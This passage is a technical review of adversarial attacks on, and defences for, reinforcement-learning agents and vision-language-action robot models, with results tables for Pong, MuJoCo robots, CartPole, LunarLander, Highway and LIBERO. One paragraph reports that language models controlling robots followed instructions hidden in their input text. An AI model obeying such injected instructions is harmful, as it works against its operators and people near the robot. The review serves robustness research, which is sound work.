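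They also introduced two defences for SAC. An earlier method, ATLA, trains an agent and an attacker in turns, which takes about twice as many steps. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by working out the attacker from the agent's own value estimates. In VALT-SOFT, the attacker shows a false observation with a probability proportional to

exp(−V/α)

where V is the value the agent can expect if it acts on that observation. With α = 1, the attacker is about seven times as likely to show an observation worth 8 to the agent as one worth 10. VALT-EPS instead searches for the single most harmful observation, much as PGD does, and mixes it with random ones.

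The table gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under the eight attacks. "Penalty" means Zhang and colleagues' penalty for changes in the policy.

| Agent | Hopper (11 inputs, ε = 0.075) | Walker2D (17 inputs, ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (17 inputs, ε = 0.15) | Ant (111 inputs, ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,018 → 871 | 3,895 → 540 | 5,917 → −128 | 5,628 → −404 |
| PPO with penalty | 3,617 → 1,528 | 4,323 → 281 | 5,613 → 2,839 | 5,543 → 3,196 |
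| WocaR-PPO | 3,689 → 1,575 | 4,579 → 3,791 | 4,388 → 1,566 | 5,501 → −637 |
| SAC | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 10,985 → −51 | 6,583 → −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 3,237 → 2,947 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,790 → 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,297 → 3,212 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 6,332 → 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 → 2,986 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 5,881 → 3,584 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

The same penalty can work with one algorithm and fail with another on the same robot. On Walker2D, it raised SAC's lowest score from 337 to 5,180 while reducing nominal reward very little. With PPO, the lowest score was 281, which was worse than without the penalty. The PPO agent had seemed very robust under MAD, scoring 4,305, and only attackers trained with SAC revealed its weakness. The MAD scores of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO in Oikarinen and colleagues' table could therefore also be far above their scores against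 a trained attacker.

HalfCheetah's natural robustness looks doubtful for the same reason. At 0.15, Nakanishi and colleagues' undefended PPO agent scored 3,821 under MAD but −128 under one of the trained attackers. We don't know how such an attacker would do at 0.075, where Oikarinen and colleagues' undefended agent seemed safe.

WocaR was nearly perfect on Pong at 5/255, but its results on the robots were mixed. WocaR-PPO did well on Walker2D, but its lowest score was about a third of its nominal reward on HalfCheetah and below zero on Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues tried to build a SAC version, but it did not work consistently across the four robots.

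Larger observations seem to make the SAC agents harder to defend. Ant has a larger observation than HalfCheetah but the same ε. SAC with the penalty kept 32% of its score on HalfCheetah and 1% on Ant. VALT-EPS kept 77% on HalfCheetah and 23% on Ant, and VALT-SOFT kept 61% and 41%. But a larger observation does not always weaken a defence, because PPO with the penalty kept slightly more on Ant (58%) than on HalfCheetah (51%). The robots also differ in their bodies and rewards, and the agents trained for longer on Ant, so observation size may not be the only cause of these differences.

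Without an attack, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 on HalfCheetah, and the three defended SAC agents in the table scored 42% to 46% lower. On Pong, by contrast, the defences in SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN did not lower scores without an attack.

Each score is an average over 20 episodes for one trained network per method, the median of several training runs. Some scores varied widely between episodes. For example, VALT-EPS's lowest average on Walker2D has a standard deviation of 2,428. The attacks also differed slightly between the two algorithms. SAC learns an action-value function that an attacker can use to find harmful observations. PPO has no such function, so the matching attack used its estimate of how good each state is.

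The right proportion of attacked experience in training also varied by task. Nakanishi and colleagues trained their HalfCheetah agents entirely on attacked observations, but doing the same on Ant made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training failed. An even mix of attacked and unattacked experience generally worked well.

A single attack strength may be wrong even within one task. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent in an open area can recover from a severe attack, whereas the same attack on a narrow bridge may make the task impossible, leaving nothing to learn from. They propose adjusting the strength in each situation so that the agent can still get at least

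worst value + α · (normal value − worst value)

If a situation is normally worth 100, the strongest attack reduces it to 20, and α is 0.3, the training attack must leave the agent able to get 44. There is little reason to worry about this in Pong with a budget of 1/255, because such a small change cannot hide the ball, but on a robot the usual budgets may well hide information the agent needs.

### CARRL: choosing the action with the best guarantee

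CARRL protects an ordinary DQN during play without changing its weights. For each action, it calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the Q-value across every true state that could have produced the observation, then takes the action with the highest bound. For example, an agent approaching a pedestrian might give swerving a Q-value of 5 with a lower bound of 1, and braking a Q-value of 4 with a lower bound of 3.5. CARRL would brake because braking has the higher lower bound, whereas an ordinary DQN would swerve.

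CARRL also calculates the most by which its chosen action could fall short of the best one. If swerving has the highest upper bound, at 6, and braking has a lower bound of 3.5, braking can be at most 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 worse than the best action for the true state. This guarantee applies to the network's Q-values, so it means little if the network has learned them badly.

The original bound, from work on image classifiers, allows the same change to every input. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents CARRL, extends it to a separate εᵢ for each input. When the attacker can change all the inputs at once, the lower bound is

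A · s + c − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

Here s is the observation, A and c come from replacing the network's nonlinear functions with straight lines, and Aᵢ is how strongly the bound depends on input i. Suppose A is (2, −5). If both inputs can change by 0.1, the last term subtracts 0.7. If the sensor for the second input is accurate to 0.02, the term subtracts only 0.3, so the agent can be less cautious. For an input that is measured exactly, εᵢ is zero.

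On CartPole, where the maximum score is 200, a one-step gradient attack of size 0.075, aimed at the action with the lowest Q-value, lowered the undefended DQN's score to 105. CARRL restored the score to 200 when set to allow for changes of up to 0.1. The network had only two layers of four units.

The collision-avoidance task is closer to driving. The agent moves at a constant 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of direction to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The attacker can change only the other agent's apparent position, so εᵢ is zero for every other input. The agent had fewer collisions when it allowed for larger errors in that position, and allowing for errors up to about 0.1 also raised its reward. Above about 0.2, the reward fell sharply because the agent became too cautious. At 2.0, it ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

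CARRL therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the attacker's budget. Under attack, the best ε was usually close to the real budget. Under random noise, it was lower than the largest possible error, because most random errors are smaller than the maximum. For a sensor with bell-shaped errors, the CARRL paper suggests taking the standard deviation from the datasheet and setting ε to twice that value, which covers about 95% of readings. In a 200-step game of CartPole, about ten readings per sensor would still fall outside that limit, and the guarantee does not cover those steps.

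The CARRL paper also argues, from a test on Pong, that the approach can work on high-dimensional inputs such as images. CARRL did help on Pong, but that test did not use the bounds. The attacker moved the ball down by up to seven pixels, and CARRL was set up in advance for this kind of attack. It made copies of the picture with the ball moved back up by different amounts, ran the network on each copy, and chose the action with the best worst case. Eight copies are enough to cover seven pixels. This method could not cover an attacker who can raise or lower each of 28,224 values by one brightness step, or leave it alone, because there would be more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures to check.

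CARRL would need bounds for the standard Pong attack, and these may be too loose on an image network without robust training. Zhang and colleagues could not certify a single Pong frame even for the version of SA-DQN trained with PGD. Loose bounds did little harm on the small collision-avoidance network, where a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1. The Pong result supports planning for the worst possible image, but not the claim that CARRL's bounds can handle images.

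### Using earlier observations

CARRL processes each observation separately, but earlier observations can help rule out some possible true states. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, a 2024 method by Sun and Zheng, tracks the states that are still possible.

1. At the start, the agent treats every state as possible.
2. When an observation arrives, it removes the states that are more than ε away from it.
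3. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value over the remaining states. It takes the action for which this value is highest.
4. It works out where that action would lead from each remaining state, and uses the results as the possible states for the next observation.

Sun and Zheng's method also uses worst cases during training to calculate the target for each Q-value. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know whether the protection comes from this training or from the cautious rule in step 3. If it came from training, the agent could use the ordinary rule during play, which needs less computation. To find out, they built PB-GT, which collects its experience in the same cautious way but learns ordinary Q-values. They tested both sets of Q-values with both rules.

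One task is a 5 × 5 grid in which each step loses 1 point, hitting a bomb loses 10 and reaching the gold earns 10. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Another task is a continuous version of the grid. The table gives average scores over 500 training runs on the 5 × 5 grid. Scores on the continuous grid are averaged over five runs, or ten for ordinary Q-learning.

| Training | Rule during play | 5 × 5 grid, no attack | 5 × 5 grid, worst case | Continuous grid, under attack |
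|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 7.4 | −969 | −20.8 |
| Worst-case targets | ordinary | −15.1 | −976 | −15.4 |
| Worst-case targets | cautious | −687 | −744 | 0.8 |
| PB-GT | ordinary | 7.5 | −950 | −17.0 |
| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −848 | 1.9 |

Most of the protection comes from the cautious rule. On the continuous grid, the rule raised the score by 16 to 19 points with either set of Q-values, and worst-case targets added no measurable benefit. On the 5 × 5 grid, worst-case targets helped somewhat, raising the score from −848 to −744.

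However, the cautious rule is not a usable defence on the 5 × 5 grid. Under this rule, the agent trained with worst-case targets wandered until the 1,000-step limit in 70% of episodes, even without an attack. It usually had to consider three or four cells, and moving towards the gold looked too risky from at least one of them. With the ordinary rule, the same Q-values usually led it straight to the gold, with a median score of 7.1. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the attacker's budget is large for such a small grid. On the continuous grid, the cautious rule reduced performance only slightly when there was no attack.

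The scores also depend on how much the attacker knows about the defence. On the 5 × 5 grid, the cautious agent trained with worst-case targets averaged −159 against attackers that had trained against it but could see only the true cell. This was better than its −687 without an attack, probably because the false observations left it fewer cells to consider. Attackers that could also see which cells the agent still considered possible lowered its average to −435.

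CartPole gives the clearest evidence for the cautious rule. Venkatesh and colleagues took DQNs with no robust training and changed only the rule for choosing actions. With the ordinary rule, they averaged 291 out of 500 under random noise and 300 under an attack that tried 32 random perturbations at each step. With the cautious rule, they scored 500 in both tests, in all five training runs. Agents that had also trained with worst-case targets scored slightly lower, at 484 and 459. PB-GT with the ordinary rule scored only 131 and 134, so its training under attack lowered its scores in both tests.

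Random perturbations are a weak attack. A trained attacker would be a better test, but it never ended an episode during training, so it had no signal to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues instead added a constant error to the pole's sensors and took the worst result from nine choices of that error. The cautious rule scored 429 and the ordinary rule 179. At ε = 0.10, in a smaller test with two runs, the cautious rule scored only 140. At 0.15 it scored 9, slightly less than the ordinary rule.

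The cautious rule took about 34 times as long per decision on CartPole, but this was still only about a millisecond. A more serious limitation is that the agent tracked the possible states using the exact equations of the cart and pole. Designers of a real robot rarely have such equations, and an Atari agent does not have the game's code. One of Sun and Zheng's deep versions instead estimates the possible states with a recurrent neural network. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried a similar network on CartPole, the agent's score without an attack fell from 499 to 132, and an attacker trained against it reduced its score to 11. The undefended agent scored 113 against its own trained attacker. A better implementation might have worked. For Atari, Sun and Zheng replaced the recurrent network with a diffusion model. That version scored 19.9 on Pong without an attack, but Venkatesh and colleagues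 did not try it on CartPole.

### Filters on landing and driving tasks

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, test defences that change only the observation, after the attack and before it reaches the agent. Their tasks are LunarLander, with 8 input numbers, and Highway, a driving simulator with 25. Neither uses images. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on each task, six in total, and used budgets from 0 to 0.05. They count 192 combinations of the six agents, four attack settings and eight defence settings. Their results table covers 126 of these, because it has no separate row for unattacked agents and omits the defence that clips every input to between −1 and 1.

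Each result under ten-step PGD is an average over the range of budgets, divided by the agent's score with no attack and no defence. A value of 1 means the agent did as well as it does without either.

| Defence | LunarLander DQN | LunarLander PPO | LunarLander SAC | Highway DQN | Highway PPO | Highway SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 1.428 | 0.590 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.004 |
| Average of last 3 observations | 0.871 | 1.316 | 0.752 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.530 |
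| Median of last 5 | 0.847 | 1.426 | 0.656 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.546 |
| Random noise | 0.804 | 1.884 | 0.556 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.429 | 1.675 | 0.346 | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Clipping of unusual values | −0.467 | −16.4 | −0.846 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.302 |
| Attack detector | −2.019 | −11.7 | −0.634 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.170 |

Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's result on LunarLander from 0.590 to 0.752, but lowered it on Highway from 1.004 to 0.530. The Highway result contradicts the claim in Mohan and colleagues' abstract that this kind of smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". Delay may be part of the reason, since the three observations are on average one step old. If the other cars move a long way between steps, a policy that steers by old positions will make mistakes. The Highway DQN was not affected, perhaps because it chooses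 from a short list of actions, while SAC sets its controls continuously.

Feature squeezing rounds each input to one of 16 levels. In an image, this can erase a small change in brightness and still leave the objects visible. But for a number that runs from −1 to 1, the levels are 0.13 apart, so rounding can change it by up to 0.067, which is more than the largest attack in the test does. On LunarLander, this rounding lowered the DQN's result under PGD from 0.848 to 0.429, a larger drop than the attack alone caused.

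The detector and clipping unusual values did even worse. The detector replaces any suspicious-looking observation with an earlier one, which is dangerous if the spacecraft really has started to tip over. On Highway, SAC needed no defence against these attacks, but the detector cut its score by more than 80%.

LunarLander PPO's results above 1 come from an agent that had learned the task poorly. Its best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Mohan and colleagues suggest that small perturbations sometimes helped it by acting as random noise. Dividing by a low normal score also exaggerates every change, which helps to explain values as extreme as −16.4.

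Highway PPO's results look suspicious for another reason. They are exactly 1.000 for every attack and every defence, including the two that ruined other agents. The most likely explanation is that this agent does the same thing whatever it sees, like the agents that ignored the screen in CoinRun. If so, its results don't measure robustness.

Even the good results may overstate the protection. The attacks use the agent's gradient but do not account for the filter, and an attacker who knows that the agent averages three observations could push all three in the same direction. The attack budgets also differ between agents, because ε limits the change to each number for DQN and PPO but the combined length of the change for SAC. Spread evenly over Highway's 25 inputs, a length of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.01 to each, so SAC may have seemed safe on Highway because the attack was weak.

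## Do the defences work on larger policies?

RADIAL worked on one network much deeper than the usual Pong DQN, and in one experiment with a related defence, wider networks were more robust. There is little other evidence on larger policies for the defences tested on Pong, and the networks they were tested on have at most a few million weights. Robot models with billions of weights have their own defences, which can help a great deal, but mostly against a patch placed in the camera's view rather than tiny changes to every pixel.

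### Width, depth and number of weights

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the IMPALA-CNN network they used on ProcGen as significantly larger than their Atari networks, but whether it is depends on how size is measured. Size can mean width (the number of units in a layer), depth (the number of layers) or parameter count (the number of weights), and these don't always increase together.

The counts in the table follow from the layer sizes. The A3C count depends on whether the network pads the edges of each picture. The IMPALA row assumes the standard version for 64 × 64 colour pictures, with 15 convolutional layers of 16 or 32 channels.

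| Network | Layers from input to output | Units in last hidden layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy on Hopper | 3 | 64 | about 5,000 |
| DQN on Pong | 5 | two parallel layers of 512 | 3.3 million |
| A3C on Pong | 6 | 512 | 0.2 to 0.9 million |
| IMPALA-CNN on ProcGen | 17 | 256 | 0.6 million |

If Oikarinen and colleagues used the standard IMPALA network, their larger network had more than three times as many layers as the DQN and did about three and a half times as many multiplications per picture, but it had only a fifth as many weights. About 98% of the DQN's weights are in the two layers of 512 units after the convolutions, where the IMPALA network has a single layer of 256 units.

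RADIAL-PPO's robustness on FruitBot shows that RADIAL can protect a deeper network, but not that it can protect one with more weights. We also can't isolate the effect of the extra depth, because the game, the learning algorithm, the picture format and the loss weight κ also changed.

### How interval bounds grow

RADIAL and one version of SA-DQN need upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs, and these bounds tend to get looser as the network grows. A rough calculation for an untrained network shows how fast this can happen.

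Networks usually start with random weights. In a common scheme called He initialisation, each weight of a unit with n inputs comes from a bell curve with variance 2/n, so the average size of a weight is 2/√(πn). If every input can move by ε, the unit's output can move by ε times the sum of the sizes of its n weights, which is about

n · 2/√(πn) · ε = 2√(n/π) · ε

This is 9 times ε for n = 64 and 26 times ε for n = 512, the numbers of inputs to each unit in the DQN's first and second layers. Replacing negative numbers with zero then halves the range on average.

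Interval bound propagation gives exact bounds for a single layer, because an attacker can change each input in whichever direction most affects a given unit. But in the next layer, it assumes that all the inputs can take their worst values at once, so the overestimate compounds from layer to layer. Over the five layers of an untrained DQN, the range grows about 630,000-fold. At ε = 1/255, the bounds allow each output to change by about 2,500 in either direction, although no position in Pong can be worth more than 100.

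In this calculation, adding layers does more harm than widening them. Doubling the inputs to a layer makes its ranges about 1.4 times as wide, but an extra layer of 512 units makes them about 13 times as wide. By the same arithmetic, the ranges in a standard IMPALA network would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, although it has far fewer weights than the DQN. These figures are illustrative and assume random weights; they were not measured on a trained agent.

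Training against the bounds can shrink them. In the earlier example, with Q(up) = 10x + 0.5, Q(down) = 10x and x between 0.4 and 0.6, the two ranges overlapped. If training lowers the shared weight from 10 to below 2.5, the ranges separate and the bounds prove that "up" is better. But if the position really becomes 10 points more valuable as x goes from 0 to 1, the network can no longer estimate its value correctly. A deeper network must shrink its ranges across more layers without losing what it needs to play well.

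RADIAL-DQN can avoid this loss because its network calculates each Q-value as the value of the state plus the advantage of the action, and RADIAL bounds only the advantages. The network can put a term shared by all actions, such as 10x, into the state's value, where a wide range does no harm.

At 1/255, Oikarinen and colleagues could not certify any action of the undefended DQNs on the four Atari games. After RADIAL training, they could certify between 98.1% and 99.8% of actions on the three games other than Pong. Once RADIAL had trained the network, tighter bounds brought little benefit. With CROWN-IBP, which SA-DQN uses and which needs more computation, RADIAL-DQN did about as well as with plain interval bounds on three games and worse on RoadRunner, where it scored 34,160 instead of 44,445 under attack at 1/255.

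On ProcGen, Oikarinen and colleagues started robust training with ε at 10⁻¹⁰ and raised it exponentially at first, which lets a deep network tighten its bounds before ε reaches its full value. Training took about eight hours, twice as long as for an ordinary agent.

The same approach may not work on much larger networks of a different type. Many robot models use transformers, whose attention layers multiply one uncertain part of the input by another. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) describes certified defences as typically loose for such networks.

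### Does more capacity help?

Early work on image classifiers gave conflicting answers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found that adversarial training needs a higher-capacity network than ordinary training, and that small networks can fail to learn at all when the training attack is strong. But the survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues cites a 2021 paper by a different Huang and colleagues as evidence that larger models can be less robust.

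A more recent comparison of image models favours size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits the success rate of attacks, in per cent, with the formula

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore have a success rate about 13 points lower. However, the average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects and natural changes in image quality or style, but not gradient attacks such as PGD, so the formula is weak evidence about the attacks used on Pong.

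*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test in reinforcement learning. It trains teams of agents, such as the traffic lights at neighbouring junctions, with a method called ERNIE. Like SA-PPO, ERNIE penalises changes in the policy's output under small perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training treats the perturbation as fixed while it adjusts the weights, but ERNIE accounts for how the perturbation would change in response, which makes training more stable.

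Bukharin and colleagues trained policies with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for each width until all four policies did about equally well in a slightly changed environment. They then tested the policies in environments further from the one used in training. The policies with 32 and 64 units got much worse, while those with 128 and 256 units were more stable and about equally robust to each other.

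The separate tuning makes the comparison fairer, because a penalty that suits a wide network might be too strong for a narrow one. But the penalty therefore changed along with the width, so even this experiment did not vary size alone. The experiment tested the policies in changed environments, not against an attacker who follows the gradient. Even the widest policy was narrower than the Pong DQN. The levelling-off at 128 units may reflect how simple the task was, and extra width might keep helping in a harder game.

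Bukharin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use wide networks. They prove that a sufficiently wide network can approximate any suitably smooth policy closely while staying nearly as smooth itself. They don't prove that training will find such a network, and the required width rises extremely fast with the number of inputs. For a target function with bounded second derivatives, the theorem requires a width of about dᵈ, where d is the number of inputs, to guarantee that the network's output changes by at most 2 per unit change in its input. This estimate ignores the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors. It gives 256 units for CartPole's four inputs, but about 285 billion for Hopper's 11. The theorem therefore offers no practical guide to how wide a Pong network should be.

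### Building a limit into the network

Another way to get a smooth policy is to design the layers of the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a limit L, whatever the weights. This constant is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, so a perturbation of length ε can move the output by at most L · ε.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tests several designs on Pong. The simplest is spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer so that it cannot increase the length of any input. Cayley layers are stricter and preserve the input's length exactly when they have equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Sandwich layers limit weights and nonlinear functions in combination, which leaves the individual weights less constrained.

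The table shows some of their results, averaged over four trained networks for each design. The estimated constant is the steepest response a gradient search found. The last column gives the average size of the smallest PGD attack that made the agent lose, compared with the size needed against the ordinary network. This attack limits the change to each pixel, as in the usual Pong tests.

| Design | Limit L | Estimated constant | Score, no attack | Attack needed |
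|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 738 | 20.1 | 1.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 5.5 |

Attacks on the Sandwich network had to be more than five times as large, and its normal score fell by only 0.6 points. Spectral normalisation with the same limit on sensitivity left the agent unable to play. It limits the whole network's sensitivity to the product of the layers' limits, but the input that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. The network therefore used less than a third of the sensitivity it was allowed. Interval bounds have a similar problem, and both kinds of bound can become looser as layers are added.

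Barbara and colleagues did not vary the size of the network. On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, they deliberately gave the ordinary and Sandwich networks about the same number of weights, using four 32-unit layers for the ordinary networks and four 21-unit layers for the Sandwich networks. The Sandwich networks coped better with attacks and with delayed observations. The design of the layers can therefore improve robustness without a larger network, so we can't isolate the effect of size by comparing networks of different designs.

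### Robot models with billions of weights

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They build on models trained on images and text, and learn to control a robot mostly by imitating demonstrations. OpenVLA, one of the best-known, has about 7 billion weights, roughly 2,000 times as many as the Pong DQN. These models are usually tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

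Trinh and colleagues attacked three undefended models on LIBERO with FGSM and PGD, as in the Pong tests but with a budget of 8/255. They also tried much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of about 51/255. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Weights | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
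| DeepThinkVLA | 3 billion | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 0.5 billion | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

The largest model performed much better than the middle one under FGSM but much worse under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that size helps. RD-VLA's FGSM score is not comparable because the perturbations used on it came from DeepThinkVLA.

Trinh and colleagues argue that size cannot explain the differences in robustness, because the models' ranking under PGD does not follow their size. That conclusion is too strong. The models also differ in their visual and language components, their training and the way they produce movements, and these differences could hide a benefit from size. In an appendix, Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that RD-VLA's weakness may partly reflect its small size.

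They also varied depth while keeping the number of weights fixed. RD-VLA passes its internal state through the same block of layers 12 times before it acts, and they tried 4 and 8 passes too. If each pass amplified the perturbation by 19%, as they had first estimated, going from 8 passes to 12 would have doubled the change in the robot's movements, but the change grew by only 0.5%. This is some evidence against a steady build-up with depth, although the model completed no tasks under attack at any of the three depths. Trinh and colleagues also found that the change in movement stops growing once the perturbation budget reaches 4/255. At 8/255 it may already have reached its maximum, in which case extra amplification would not have been visible.

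Language models that control robots face a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that reaches the model. *RIPA* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed such instructions every time, while an 8-billion-parameter model resisted direct commands to ignore its task but was vulnerable to other forms of the attack. *RIPA* notes that the models also differ in family and safety training, so the result shows only that size alone does not provide robustness.

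#### Fine-tuning the visual encoder

Most attacks on these robot models use a patch, a small area, such as a sticker on the table, that the attacker can fill with any colours. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used patches of 50 × 50 pixels, which cover 5% of a 224 × 224 picture. Their attack, EDPA, looks for a patch that changes the output of the visual encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model.

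Their defence retrains only the encoder, to minimise

½ · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ · ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

Here v is a picture, E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. The first term keeps the encoder's output on ordinary pictures the same, and the second brings its output on attacked pictures close to its output on the ordinary versions. The aim is similar to SA-DQN's, but this defence protects the encoder's output instead of the final choice of action. It needs no interval bounds and does not change the large language component.

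EDPA made the original OpenVLA fail every task. After fine-tuning, the failure rate fell to 39% on Spatial but only to 91% on Long. The defence also lowered the failure rate by an average of 19 points under UADA, an attack that Xu and colleagues did not use in training. Without an attack, the failure rate rose by 1.6 points.

The results for undefended models again suggest that vulnerability depends on more than size. Under EDPA, OpenVLA-OFT failed about 65% of tasks, compared with 100% for OpenVLA, although both have about 7 billion weights. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, which may explain part of the difference.

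#### Moving a defence from one task to another

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come much closer to transferring a trained defence than the Atari experiments do. They fine-tune the encoder under attack on one group of tasks and record how each weight changes. They then add these changes to the encoder of a model trained for another group of tasks, without any adversarial training on the new tasks.

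They also combine the changes from two groups, Spatial and Object. Simply averaging them works less well than using Spatial's alone, perhaps because the two sets point in almost unrelated directions, so their average is too small. Multiplying the average by 1.35 restores the typical size of the original changes. On Goal, this raised success under a patch attack from 76.6% to 95.4%. Multiplying by 2 instead lowered it to 74.2%.

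The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT with patches in both camera views. The attacker designed the "old" patches for the undefended model and the "new" ones for the defended model.

| Defence | Goal, no attack | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, no attack | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Changes from Spatial | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
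| Changes from Spatial and Object, rescaled | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the tasks themselves | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

The defence trained elsewhere did almost as well as one trained on the tasks themselves. New patches did much more damage on Long, including against the defence trained there, so the results with old patches overstate how much the defences protect.

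The method also worked on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each of four tasks in each condition. Printed patches cut the average success rate of π₀, another robot model, from 68% to 20%, and the transferred defence raised it to 46%.

This kind of transfer requires the models to have the same design and start from the same encoder weights. Two Atari agents trained separately from random weights do not meet the second condition, even if their networks have the same layers. The protection also works only against attacks that the original defence could handle. When the changes came from training against EDPA, OpenVLA completed only 2% of Goal tasks under AGSD, an attack that misdirects the model's attention. With changes from SARF, a defence that also works against AGSD, it completed 72%.

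#### Defences that treat the model as a black box

Some large models write out a plan before they act, which allows a defence that a Pong agent cannot use. Trinh and colleagues tested a check that compares DeepThinkVLA's plan with its movements and the original instruction. When they replaced an object in the plan with a random one, the check distinguished altered plans from normal ones almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the altered plan also mentioned the correct object.

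*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids interval growth by using only the network's inputs and outputs. It covers parts of the image and checks whether the robot's planned movement changes.

1. Prepare a set of square masks, placed so that at least one of them will completely cover any patch up to a chosen size.
2. Cover the picture with one mask and calculate the movement.
3. Add each of the masks in turn as a second mask, and calculate the movement again.
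4. If the movement stays nearly the same every time, carry it out. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide any patch within the size limit, however the attacker made it, so an accepted movement is close to one the model would produce without seeing the patch. This guarantees a consistent movement, but the robot may still fail its task because the masks may also hide something it needs to see.

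Under patch attacks on LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks with this defence, and all of those successes had a certificate covering every movement. π₀ completed 83.5% of tasks with the defence, or 61.75% counting only successes with such a certificate. On a real robot, the defence raised the success rate of a newer model, π₀.₅, from 40% to 60%, but this is a difference of only two successes in ten trials.

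Model size affects this method mainly through the computation each decision needs. With 64 masks, a decision takes about 65 runs of the model if the first mask passes. If none passes, it takes more than 4,000 runs in the worst case, but it can take far fewer because the method drops a first mask as soon as one check fails. Even 65 runs per decision is a lot of computation for a network with billions of weights. The guarantee also doesn't cover the usual Pong attack, because an attacker who changes every pixel by 1/255 leaves no small area for a mask to hide.

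## Do agents trained on different games share the same weaknesses?

Agents trained on different games share some weaknesses. A perturbation computed on an agent for another Atari game can make a Pong agent lose almost every point, and perturbations computed on undefended agents can also defeat defended ones. One shared weakness is enough for an attack to transfer, but a defence may fail in a second game because it has to deal with all of each agent's weaknesses.

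Agents trained on different games may fail for the same general reason, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that tiny changes add up across thousands of inputs. If so, training against tiny changes should help in any game with pictures, although each agent would need its own training. The agents may also fail under the same specific perturbations, because their networks react to the same faint patterns. A network that learned to ignore such a pattern on Pong might then keep ignoring it in other games, so part of the trained defence could transfer. If each game creates its own patterns, what the network learned on Pong would not help elsewhere.

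### Attacks that work on several agents for one game

Huang and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. They then computed FGSM perturbations on one agent and tested them on another trained on the same game. The perturbations harmed the original agent most, agents trained with the same algorithm less, and agents trained with a different algorithm least. Even across algorithms, the perturbations lowered scores significantly in most of the games, especially at larger ε.

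All these agents had the same network design, which may have helped the attacks carry over. Attacks also don't transfer reliably. In the 2026 comparison of input filters on Pong, FGSM perturbations from a substitute network barely hurt an undefended DQN.

When Huang and colleagues let the attacker make large changes to a few pixels, perturbations transferred between training algorithms and were almost as effective as those made with access to the target's weights. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one. This could fool any agent that follows the ball, so it shows that the agents learned the same game, not that their networks share a flaw.

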